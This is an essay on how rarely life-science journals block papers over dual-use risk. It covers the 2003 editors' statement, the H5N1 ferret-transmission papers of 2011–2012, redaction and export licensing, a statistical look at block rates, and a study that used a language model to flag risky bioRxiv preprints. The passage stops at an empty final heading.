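# How rarely journals block papers over dual-use risk, and what that implies for AI research

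## How journals screen for dual-use risk, and how few papers they have stopped

Since 2003, several leading life-science journals have screened submissions for findings that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. They flag very few papers and refuse almost none. Between 2005 and 2008, the group that publishes *Nature* received about 74,000 biology submissions, flagged 28 and refused none on these grounds. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), a large publisher of research on pathogens, had by its own account never refused or cut a paper for this reason as of 2023. A security scholar who reviewed the record in 2016 knew of only two such refusals at any journal.

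Below, "venue-level review" means screening by the journal, conference or preprint server that receives finished work. AI researchers also publish work that others could use to cause harm, so biology's two decades of experience may show what this kind of review can do.

Almost any technique in biology could help somebody do damage, so a useful filter needs a narrower criterion than possible misuse. According to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, distinguished dual-use research from dual-use research of concern (DURC) in 2007. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. DURC is the small part of it whose results someone could apply directly to pose a significant threat, for instance to public health or agriculture. The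 word "directly" does the most to narrow the definition. Harris (2016) objected in testimony to a National Academies committee that the definition covers deliberate misuse but leaves out laboratory mistakes, which can also endanger the public.

### The 2003 editors' statement

Before 2001, Western governments that worried about biological weapons mostly tried to control the pathogens themselves. Two events that year turned attention to published information. Australian scientists working on a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had made an unusually lethal mousepox virus, and in the autumn somebody mailed anthrax to targets in the United States. George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called for biology to "lose its innocence" and wanted procedures to vet research and, where necessary, restrict it.

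Journal editors met in January 2003 to decide how they would respond. In *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, a talk he gave to NSABB as editor-in-chief of *Nature*, Campbell (2005) said the participants included the editors of *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with ASM's president and several of its journal editors. Officials from the White House science office, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the CIA also attended. According to Campbell, the officials wanted scientists to address the problem themselves and were not, at that point, asking for tighter restrictions, but the possibility that Congress would act "loomed large".

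In their statement from the meeting, the editors accepted that one of them may sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", in which case "the paper should be modified, or not be published". The 32 editors, mostly American, made this commitment voluntarily. According to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, they urged other journals to set up their own review processes. They also wanted papers to keep enough detail for independent verification but omit any information that would endanger the public. Those two requests can conflict, because the detail that lets a colleague repeat an experiment may be the detail that a malicious reader needs.

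Some critics thought the statement was too restrictive, and others thought it was too weak. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow said that editors needed a definition of what they were supposed to hold back. The Public Library of Science, an open-access publisher, opposed censorship outright, while Richard Meyer of the US Centers for Disease Control thought journals should restrict key details.

Later in 2003, a National Academies committee under the biologist Gerald Fink came close to defining dual-use risk when it named seven kinds of experiment that deserved further review. They include work that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more virulent or more transmissible, or help it escape detection. The committee mainly intended the list for reviewing research before it began, but journals ended up asking very similar questions about finished papers.

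### What happens to a manuscript

ASM has the most fully documented procedure. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes several checks that run in parallel, followed by a chain of people who review whatever they flag.

Software first scans each manuscript for worrying terms, including the names of select agents (pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as dangerous). People then assess the manuscript against a set of questions. The July 2022 version of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM)'s *Editor Checklist* has eight. One is whether the paper focuses on a select agent. The other seven concern the experiments' effects, such as greater virulence, resistance to a clinically useful drug, a change in the range of hosts, or the return of an extinct pathogen. Peer reviewers can also flag security concerns. By 2011, ASM's review forms had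 checkboxes for this, and ticking one alerted the editor.

A flagged paper goes to the journal's editor-in-chief and may then go to a committee that includes current and former members of NSABB. The process was shorter in 2005, when, according to Campbell, the journal's editor and the chair of ASM's publications board reviewed every select-agent manuscript between them.

After such a review, editors can publish the paper as it stands, remove the harmful details, publish it with a commentary that puts the work in context, or reject it. Daniel Salsbury, managing editor of PNAS, listed these options in *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, his account in Science Editor of a meeting that NSABB convened in January 2011. Gordon and colleagues note that some of ASM's flagged papers appeared alongside editorials.

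Combining a word search with open questions matters because each catches what the other misses. A search for listed names is quick and consistent, but it misses a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar point about government policy in an October 2023 letter, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. It argued that lists are static and encourage "box-checking", and that oversight should start from the risk of the particular project.

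The *Nature* journals went further in that direction from the start. After the 2003 meeting Campbell recruited informal advisers with defence connections, including scientists at US national laboratories and at Porton Down, the British government's defence research site. Any security concern about a manuscript went to a small monitoring group of Campbell, two other senior editors and the chief editor of the journal concerned. The group asked its advisers for an open-ended judgement, without a checklist, on whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons, because, Campbell explained, the editors could not anticipate risks that were not obvious. The advisers stayed anonymous, as ordinary referees do, but authors learned whether security advice had informed the decision on their paper.

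This arrangement depends heavily on someone noticing a problem. It is also hard for outsiders to check, as Campbell acknowledged. In October 2004 *Nature* published a study of influenza viruses carrying a protein from the 1918 pandemic strain. Experts within the US risk-assessment system had seen the paper before publication, but critics still complained that the journal's risk assessment was neither transparent nor democratically accountable.

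Springer Nature now publishes these journals. Under its current policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, editors may take expert advice or send a manuscript to peer review specifically for dual-use risk. They decline it if the risk outweighs the benefit, and may correct, retract or remove a paper that is already published.

Salsbury reported that *Science* and PNAS both asked authors to identify their own work as possible DURC, and that editors might then consult security experts. *Science* and ASM later each contributed one of the eight case studies behind Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023), in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*. Greene and colleagues relied on organisations' own reports and did not try to measure whether the practices work, which they considered exceptionally difficult. So although the procedures at the leading journals are reasonably well described, their effectiveness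 has hardly been measured.

### The counts

A journal's flag rate is the share of submissions that its editors single out for extra review of misuse risk, and its block rate is the share they refuse because of that risk. The table gives the counts that journals have made public, directly or through others.

| Journals and period | Source | Submissions | Flagged | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
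| ASM, 2001–2002 | ASM's own count | about 14,000 | 224 on select agents (1.6%), of which 2 of elevated concern (0.014%) | 0; both papers of concern to appear with modifications |
| ASM, up to June 2005 | Campbell | not given | over 500 select-agent papers | 0 |
| ASM, sample after the 2003 statement | Rappert | 16,000 | 3 (0.019%) | not given |
| PNAS, up to June 2005 | Campbell | not given | over 100 papers involving high-priority bioterrorism agents | 0; one paper delayed |
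| *Science*, up to June 2005 | Campbell | not given | not given | "no decisions affected (to be checked)" |
| *Nature* journals, up to June 2005 | Campbell | not given | "several" | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–2008 | Rappert | 74,000 | 28 (0.038%) | 0 |
| ASM, up to February 2023 | Gordon and colleagues | not given | not given | 0 refused, 0 redacted |

Nature's editors flagged about one biology paper in 2,600, and ASM's sent about one in 5,300 of the later sample to extra review. Both rates appear to be on the order of a few papers in every ten thousand, but they are not strictly comparable because each publisher decided for itself what counted as a flag. The definition greatly affects the rate. If ASM had counted every paper about a select agent, it would have flagged 1.6% of its 2001–2002 submissions, more than a hundred times the share that worried its editors.

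Some entries in the table are weaker than they look. Campbell marked the one for *Science* "to be checked", and he was speaking for a rival journal. Rappert gives no specific citation for the 3 in 16,000, and took the Nature figures from an earlier publication. The block rate for the Nature group is also based on few real decisions. If its editors had been inclined to refuse one flagged paper in twenty, they would still have had roughly a one-in-four chance of refusing none of the 28 flagged papers. The zero is therefore good evidence that refusals are very rare among all submissions, but much weaker evidence of how editors treat a paper that has alarmed them.

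A survey by Patrone, Resnik and Chin looked beyond the famous titles. In 2011 they questioned 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 27 countries. None had ever refused a submission on biosecurity grounds, but only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, so for the other 116 the question had hardly come up. About three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider biosecurity risks. According to Harris, roughly a third accepted that national security might require some sort of censorship, and nine in ten of the journals without a dual-use policy had no plans to write one. (Harris gives the same figure, 11 of 127, for journals that did have a written policy, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

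An earlier survey by Resnik and colleagues had similar results. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that they wrote to 400 randomly chosen journals and heard back from 155. Of those, 7.7% had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. In 2021, *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reported that most journals still had no written policy.

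The table's last entry, that ASM "has never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns", is its broadest claim. It may conflict with the society's first count, in which two papers of elevated concern were due to appear with modifications. The two statements are compatible if the changes added safety information or toned down the wording, but not if they removed sensitive detail, which would be redaction. It is unclear which kind of change was made to the two papers, and other accounts of journal practice describe both. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) describes editors who almost always publish in full and usually ask authors for more detail on biosafety and biosecurity. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) mentions "several occasions" on which an editor persuaded authors to redact or modify details.

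In an October 2023 letter, ASM called its process rigorous and offered it as a model for other publishers, but the latest known statement of its results is the February 2023 case study. No figures from ASM, *Science* or the *Nature* journals for 2024, 2025 or 2026 have surfaced, and the last published flag rate for any of them covers submissions from 2008 or earlier.

### The papers that journals did stop, delay or cut

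PNAS came close to blocking a paper in 2005. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu had submitted a model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal followed its screening procedures, found no reason to stop the paper and accepted it after the referees approved it. Then a reporter's enquiry reached the Department of Health and Human Services, which contacted the National Academy of Sciences, the publisher of PNAS. By Campbell's account, the department had advised against publication when the author first consulted it, but the author denied receiving an answer. The Academy held the paper briefly, talked to government representatives and then published it with an accompanying editorial.

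The two known refusals came to light at an international meeting that NSABB hosted in 2008. Nightingale's October 2015 letter, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recounts what one editor reported there. The editor's journal had received a manuscript describing a way to hide smallpox virus from the usual tests. The author would not revise it to her satisfaction, so the journal rejected it, and it later appeared elsewhere. The second manuscript modelled airborne anthrax attacks, and the journal rejected it after explaining its concerns to the author. Harris, writing in 2016, knew of no other refusals since NSABB's creation more than a decade earlier. However, a quiet refusal leaves no public trace, and these two are known only because an editor disclosed them.

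Refusal changed where the smallpox paper appeared but did not keep it from readers. Journals had no system for preventing a rejected paper from being published elsewhere. Campbell said in 2005 that *Nature* kept a rejected author's confidence by default, although editors could alert the authorities at their discretion. Editors at the 2011 meeting discussed whether one journal should warn another about a paper it had turned away, and left this to be decided case by case. Many of them advised against contacting the author's institution unless an editor suspected misconduct such as fabrication or plagiarism. Editors at the 2008 meeting were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for upstream review, meaning checks by funders and institutions that begin before the research does.

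The clearest case of redaction, which is publication with sensitive details removed, dates from 2013. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* accepted two articles on a new type of botulinum toxin that, on Harris's account, existing antisera could not counter, and published them without the genetic sequence after the authors agreed to leave it out. A few months later, *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2014), in ASM's journal *mBio*, described the problem as a conflict between the benefits of free access to data and the need to keep others from misusing it. Harris thought that editors everywhere could agree to ask for voluntary redaction, so that different journals would treat similar papers alike. Redaction would still depend on the author, and the smallpox paper's author was unwilling to withhold details and found another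 publisher.

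## The 2011–2012 H5N1 papers and the US biosecurity board

In the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Each group had altered H5N1 bird flu in the laboratory so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. This was the kind of result the editors had worried about in 2003.

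H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. By May 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress. Nearly all of these people had been in close contact with infected poultry. Before the two studies, scientists did not know whether the virus could ever pass easily between mammals. If it began to spread between people and stayed as deadly, it could cause a catastrophic pandemic.

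The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, but Gottron and Shea report that it did not know the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their manuscripts. Members of NSABB later credited the researchers, referees, journals and government with recognising the problem before publication. Deciding what to do about the papers was harder, and the government put that question to NSABB.

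### The case for withholding the details

In November 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and mutation data that would let somebody repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to add text about the purpose of the research and their safety precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. Officials also began planning for managed access, which would give the sensitive details to approved users such as flu researchers and health agencies.

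The board's members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They argued that governments could start preparing for a pandemic once they knew that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but that the experimental details could help a person, an organisation or a government make such a virus. Publishing the result without the details, they thought, would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the risk. They compared their position to that of physicists working on nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

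Wendy Barclay, a flu virologist at Imperial College London, doubted the case for restricting the details. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, she said the mutations were not especially surprising and that anyone with a reasonable knowledge of the field could probably guess them. She said other experts needed the technical details to judge whether the findings were sound. She also asked who would qualify to see the restricted information, and who would decide.

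Her point about guessing weakens the case for redaction, but it also weakens the objection that redaction keeps information from legitimate researchers, since specialists among them might work out the missing details too. They would still lack confirmation that their guesses were right, and a health agency deciding which viruses to watch for would want that confirmation.

### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

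On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on work with the H5N1 viruses that could already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would also observe it. The pause ended up lasting about a year. Meanwhile, both journals held back the papers without being ordered to.

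WHO then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that full disclosure was better for public health. Before publication, they wanted a plan to explain the research to the public and a review of the safety and security questions it raised.

The participants favored publishing mainly because the data could help laboratories spot dangerous changes in wild viruses early, and might help with vaccines. Another consideration was the global system for sharing flu samples. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries share potentially pandemic viruses and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Gottron and Shea warned that countries might become less willing to send samples if others restricted the results.

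The group's consensus was that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health agencies urgently needed the information. Some participants pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could reconstruct the redacted details. Nobody had a practical way to get those details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential.

Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both served on NSABB, write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that almost everyone at the meeting was an influenza researcher. The participants' preference for publication is therefore better evidence of what flu specialists thought than of how security experts would have weighed the risk. But the practical objections to redaction do not depend on who raised them, and NSABB soon faced the same ones.

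### Why redaction failed

US policy offered very little between full publication and secrecy. Under the Reagan administration's 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189, the government should classify any results of fundamental research that it needs to restrict and let the rest circulate freely. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, argue that classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the researchers had done it in an unclassified setting.

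The directive restrains the government, but authors and editors can still agree to leave something out, as they did with the botulinum toxin sequence in 2013. This was harder with H5N1 because many people had a good reason to see the details that would be left out. *Science* and *Nature* said they would accept the board's advice only if someone created a way to share those details with public health officials and others who needed them.

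No such system existed, and nobody had clear authority to run one. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, wrote in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* that no body was able and willing to decide who should receive the information, because one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. Gottron and Shea added that someone would have to store the material, vet current and future researchers, and penalise those who passed it on. They also noted that scientists discuss unpublished results at seminars and conferences, so some of the information might already have spread. They thought enough federal investment might overcome these obstacles, but a new system would have taken time to build, and the papers were already awaiting publication.

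Export controls also made withheld findings harder to share. US export rules cover technical information about certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. They exempt fundamental research, but only if scientists publish it and share it broadly. Withholding part of a paper could forfeit that exemption, so researchers might need a licence to show the missing part to a colleague abroad, or even to a foreign scientist working in the United States. Harris replied that officials could still grant the licence. On this view, licensing would give them an orderly legal way to decide who should see the rare findings that were too dangerous to publish. Licensing would have been a reasonable basis for managed access, but nobody had set up such a system by early 2012.

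### The March 2012 reversal

After the Geneva meeting, NIH asked both groups for revised manuscripts, and NSABB met on 29 and 30 March to review them. The members heard from the authors and received unpublished epidemiological data and a classified security briefing. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, they also learned that redaction would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible, which left them with a yes-or-no decision on each paper.

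NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board's members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

The board split over Fouchier's paper partly because members disagreed about what the data showed. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air, and that the paper therefore would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority concluded that the altered virus appeared to spread this way and to be as pathogenic as the original strain. They considered the information "immediately and directly enabling". They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because that work used less virulent strains.

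The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to improve surveillance and vaccine planning, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They also said existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

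The manuscripts had changed, the board had new information, and its preferred option was no longer available, all within four months. Gottron and Shea note that the board did not rank its reasons, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the reversal. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that a flawed review had produced flawed decisions. The reversal therefore does not show that the original advice was mistaken. Some members may still have preferred redaction if it had been workable. The board urged the government to develop a system for controlled access quickly, because it expected more findings that should not circulate widely. In 2016, it reported that efforts to create such a system had so far been unsuccessful (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*).

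The government did change its oversight of the research it funded. In the same week as the March meeting, it released a policy requiring agencies to check funded projects involving any of 15 listed agents and toxins for DURC. NIH's first check covered 785 projects and identified ten as DURC, seven of them on influenza.

### The Dutch export licence

The US health secretary and the head of NIH accepted the board's new advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. Fouchier still needed the Dutch government's permission. A minister had said in March that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit. Another member of the government thought the government could block publication by refusing a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

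In mid-April Fouchier said he would send the revised manuscript to *Science* without applying for an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for this at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier then applied under protest and received the licence before the end of the month. *Science* published the paper on 22 June, about seven months after the board had first advised against printing it in full.

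Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. In September 2013 a district court upheld the requirement and ruled that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic research, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. An appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. It did not decide whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

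Harris considers the Dutch licence an interesting precedent. It was the only legally binding control on publication that anyone used in the affair, but it came the year after *Science* received the original manuscript.

### The board's other manuscripts

By July 2016 NSABB had reviewed six manuscripts at the government's request. The table, based on an NIH list that Harris supplied to the National Academies, shows what the board advised.

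| Manuscripts | Received | Board's advice | Published in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two on the 1918 flu virus | September 2005 | Publish, with more on the public health benefits | *Science* and *Nature* |
| One on smallpox virus genomes | November 2005 | Publish, with context such as safety measures | *Science* |
| One on an anthrax vaccine | November 2011 | Correct scientific weaknesses, which would probably remove the concern | *Vaccine* |
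| Two on H5N1 | November 2011 | Withhold details; in March 2012, publish the revised versions | *Nature* and *Science* |

All six papers were published, and the board advised withholding details only from the H5N1 papers. The closest comparison is the 1918 papers, one of which described reconstructing a virus that had killed tens of millions of people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, that paper's authors had already consulted federal health officials at the journal's urging when the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted at the last minute that the board examine it.

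The board approved the paper unanimously, but Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published it "even if the NSABB had voted otherwise". He argued that editors should listen to officials, but that the government could stop a paper only by classifying it. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), *Science* ran the paper with an editorial but without the text changes the board had suggested.

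Evans and colleagues take Kennedy's remark as a sign that leaving such decisions to scientists and publishers is dangerous. But Kennedy was speaking hypothetically, since the board had already approved publication. When the board did object in 2011, *Science*, by then edited by Bruce Alberts, held Fouchier's paper for months. Alberts later called for an international system to assess such research and give approved users access to whatever could not be published openly.

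### How much the journals decided

The journals were more cooperative in 2012 than Kennedy's remark suggests, but they did not decide the outcome alone. The government requested the review, and the board proposed redaction. The authors' clarifications in Geneva led to a second review, for which the board received a classified briefing that no journal could have arranged. Both journals published the papers after the board changed its mind.

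*Nature*'s editors maintained that the decision to publish had always been theirs. They had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and they announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future. But they published only after the board had reversed its position, so the case does not show whether they would have published against its advice.

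## What the low numbers do and do not show

A journal that refuses no papers over misuse risk may be missing the dangerous ones, or it may receive hardly any. It may also see them too late for a refusal to make much difference. The journals' counts fit all three explanations, but each calls for a different response: better screening, no change, or earlier review of research.

### The filter may be failing

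Rappert asked why a decade of reviews had found so little. Part of his answer is that nobody knows how to do the assessment. To estimate a paper's risk, an editor has to guess who might use it, what capability they might build and when, and how well existing countermeasures would work. Biological attacks have been too rare to provide a baseline, and any state or terrorist programmes are secret. Most biologists also know little about the abilities or intentions of people who might misuse their work.

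Reviewers usually presume that research will eventually do some good, but they expect somebody to show evidence of the risks. A worrying result can even seem more valuable because it points to a threat that needs a countermeasure. Rappert concluded that reviewers working this way were highly unlikely ever to find that the risks outweighed the benefits.

Incentives also favor publication. Authors want to publish, editors want striking papers, and funders want results. The people who would be harmed by misuse have no say in the decision. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland saw a conflict of interest in letting researchers judge their own work, and proposed independent review by people with scientific and security expertise.

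Lists of agents also leave gaps in oversight. In 2021, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, US rules required federally funded institutions to assess dual-use risk only for seven classes of experiment on a list of 15 agents. The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on the list, although American researchers had by then published about 52,000 articles mentioning the virus or the disease.

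Reviewers also assess one paper at a time, while knowledge accumulates over many. Authors can often reply that earlier work already pointed to their result. The Australian mousepox researchers argued that other studies, before and after their 2001 paper, also indicated how to make viruses deadlier. Those studies attracted little attention, which suggests that publicity partly shapes what reviewers consider dangerous.

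### Dangerous papers may be rare

Most biology research falls far outside the definition of DURC. Even a worrying paper supplies only part of what a malicious reader needs. Rappert notes that making biological weapons also takes practical skills that people do not learn from reading.

Funders, who see research before journals do, have also found very little. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, had identified three proposals for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006 and judged none to be of concern overall. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both on scientific merit. Denmark's biosecurity centre, which licenses some sensitive projects, told Rappert it had identified no DURC publications.

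Reviewers seldom find much to worry about, even in work on the most dangerous agents. NIH classed 1.3% of such projects as DURC in 2012, and ASM had elevated concerns about 0.9% of its select-agent papers in 2001–2002. The criteria differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both figures suggest that few papers on dangerous topics are themselves dangerous.

Some hazardous material also never reaches an editor. In a 2007 survey of American scientists with an interest in the life sciences, nearly one in six said they had changed their research, their collaborations or how they communicated their work because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to answer. The botulinum toxin researchers also held material back, withholding the sequence from their papers after consulting several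 federal agencies.

Rappert thinks the survey suggests that scientists notice risks that formal reviews miss. That is consistent with authors removing some of the danger themselves, but the survey cannot show how much.

The growth of biodefence research makes it harder to explain the low numbers by saying that concerning papers are rare. After 2001 the US government increased its spending on this research by billions of dollars, much of it for civilian work of the kind most likely to raise concern, yet reviewers still flagged very little. The head of the NIH institute that distributed much of the money reportedly said that NIH had never, in recent decades, concluded in hindsight that it had funded or published something improperly. That is mildly reassuring, but NIH was judging its own decisions.

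### Review may come too late

By the time an editor sees a manuscript, the researchers have done the experiment and may have described it to colleagues. If the journal refuses the paper, they can try another, as happened with the smallpox manuscript. They can also post it on a preprint server before any journal has looked at it, and *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* points out that nobody can effectively redact a paper after that. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya, 2020) says that preprints get no biosecurity scrutiny, and that most journals do not always look carefully either.

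Funders have more options than journal editors. The 2005 papers on the 1918 flu virus followed a long line of published research, so officials could have questioned the work years before *Science* and *Nature* received the results. They could also have asked whether to fund that line of research at all, which editors cannot decide. Rappert argues that this would not be an unusual intrusion on science, because funders with limited budgets already choose some lines of work over others.

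However, earlier review cannot catch everything. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* accepts that many concerns become apparent only when researchers write up their findings. A funder reading a proposal for a rodent contraceptive might well not have foreseen that the work would produce an unusually lethal mousepox virus. Rappert also disputes the common assumption that nobody can contain knowledge once it exists. If using a finding takes skill as well as information, a journal may still slow the finding's spread by withholding details.

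### Why the block rate cannot decide

If editors never refuse harmless papers by mistake, the block rate is the product of three quantities:

block rate = P × D × R

P is the share of submissions that are dangerous, D is the share of dangerous papers that reviewers spot, and R is the share of spotted papers that editors refuse. Journals can count refusals, but nobody has measured P or D.

Two very different situations would lead the Nature group to block the same share of its 74,000 biology submissions, on average. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 submissions is dangerous and the journals stop 1% of those, perhaps because reviewers spot a tenth of them and editors refuse a tenth of what the reviewers spot. Or suppose that only 1 in 1,000,000 is dangerous and the journals stop every one.

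| Assumption | Dangerous papers submitted | Refusals expected | Dangerous papers published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 dangerous, 1% stopped | 7.4 | 0.07 | about 7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 dangerous, all stopped | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

The journals reported refusing no papers, and in both cases the chance of that result would be about 93%. But they would have published about seven dangerous papers in one case and none in the other.

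Because the journals recorded no refusals in 74,000 submissions, their true average is probably below three per 74,000. With an average of three, they would have had only about a 5% chance of recording none. They probably received fewer than three dangerous papers if they stop every one, but could have received as many as 300 if they stop one in a hundred.

None of the 28 flagged papers was refused, but the true refusal rate for such papers could still be as high as about 10% (a 95% bound). Editors who refuse 10% of flagged papers would refuse none out of 28 about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the 28 decisions were independent, but a few editors at one publisher probably made most of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

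Flagged papers may also be mostly false alarms. If only three of the 28 were dangerous, editors who refused half the dangerous papers they spotted would still have had a one-in-eight chance of refusing none of the three. So the lack of refusals does not show that editors would let a clearly dangerous paper through.

The formula also has no term for whether a refusal keeps the findings from readers. A journal could spot and refuse every dangerous paper and still achieve little if their authors published elsewhere. So review could come too late whether dangerous papers are common or rare.

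### What a language model flagged in preprints

One way to estimate P is to search a large body of papers without relying on editors' flags. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 52,713 preprints that biologists posted on the server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, using only titles and abstracts. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms picked out 2,361 preprints (4.5%), and the team gave the 1,000 most recent of those to a language model, GPT-4.1.

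The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine for dual-use research of concern (DURC), three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five for sensitive technical detail. It scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. The team flagged 232 papers, 114 of which met the threshold for DURC.

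If the 1,000 papers were typical of all 2,361 and the keyword search missed nothing, the model would have flagged about 0.5% of the preprints for DURC. That is roughly 13 times the Nature group's flag rate, but well below the 1.6% of ASM submissions that concerned select agents.

The gap does not show that editors miss 12 dangerous papers for every one they catch. The model's threshold was low, because a score of 3 required only "clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence". In an example the team gave the model, a study comparing how existing flu strains spread scored 3 for deliberate enhancement because the comparison implied that the virus could adapt. An editor could reasonably decide such a paper needed no security review. The team says it does not regard the flagged preprints as dangerous or their authors as negligent. One bat coronavirus study that met the threshold appeared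 in *PLoS Pathogens* in 2026.

The validation was fairly weak. The model gave very low scores to 500 random preprints that the keyword search had excluded, and even lower scores to 500 from a server that mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. This shows that it can separate pathogen research from other work, but doesn't test the harder task of separating dangerous pathogen research from the rest. A second model, gpt-oss:120b, gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags probably depends heavily on the choice of model.

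GPT-4.1 was also not very consistent from run to run. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, its scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached the minimum for exploratory work, and none reached the level for reliable conclusions. Several criteria also have different names in different tables of the paper, which makes their individual results hard to interpret. Most importantly, no panel of experts checked the flags on a large scale.

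The method could also miss dangerous papers, because the model's input left out methods sections, which usually contain the details that matter most for misuse. The sample of 500 excluded preprints is also too small to rule out rare cases. Even if none was hazardous, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or about 300 of the 50,000 papers the search excluded.

The study shows that many more papers touch on DURC categories than journals flag, but not how many of those papers are dangerous. It would be more useful for choosing papers for experts to read.

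### A paper that passed review and stayed controversial

Better detection would not settle what editors should do with the papers they spot. In 2018 *PLoS ONE* published a paper by Noyce, Lederman and Evans, who had synthesised horsepox virus and presented it as a vaccine. Critics worried that the work made it easier to recreate smallpox, a close relative. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the paper among those that reviewers decided to publish after discussion of their dual-use risk. In 2020, Minari and colleagues still cited it as an example of research whose justification people disputed.

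Reviewers clearly noticed the problem, but people will disagree about whether they judged it correctly, depending on whether they think the paper's benefits outweighed its dangers. Either way, the case does not raise the block rate. NSABB members were similarly divided over the H5N1 papers. Any estimate of how many dangerous papers journals publish therefore depends on who decides what counts as dangerous.

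### Experiments that regulators refused

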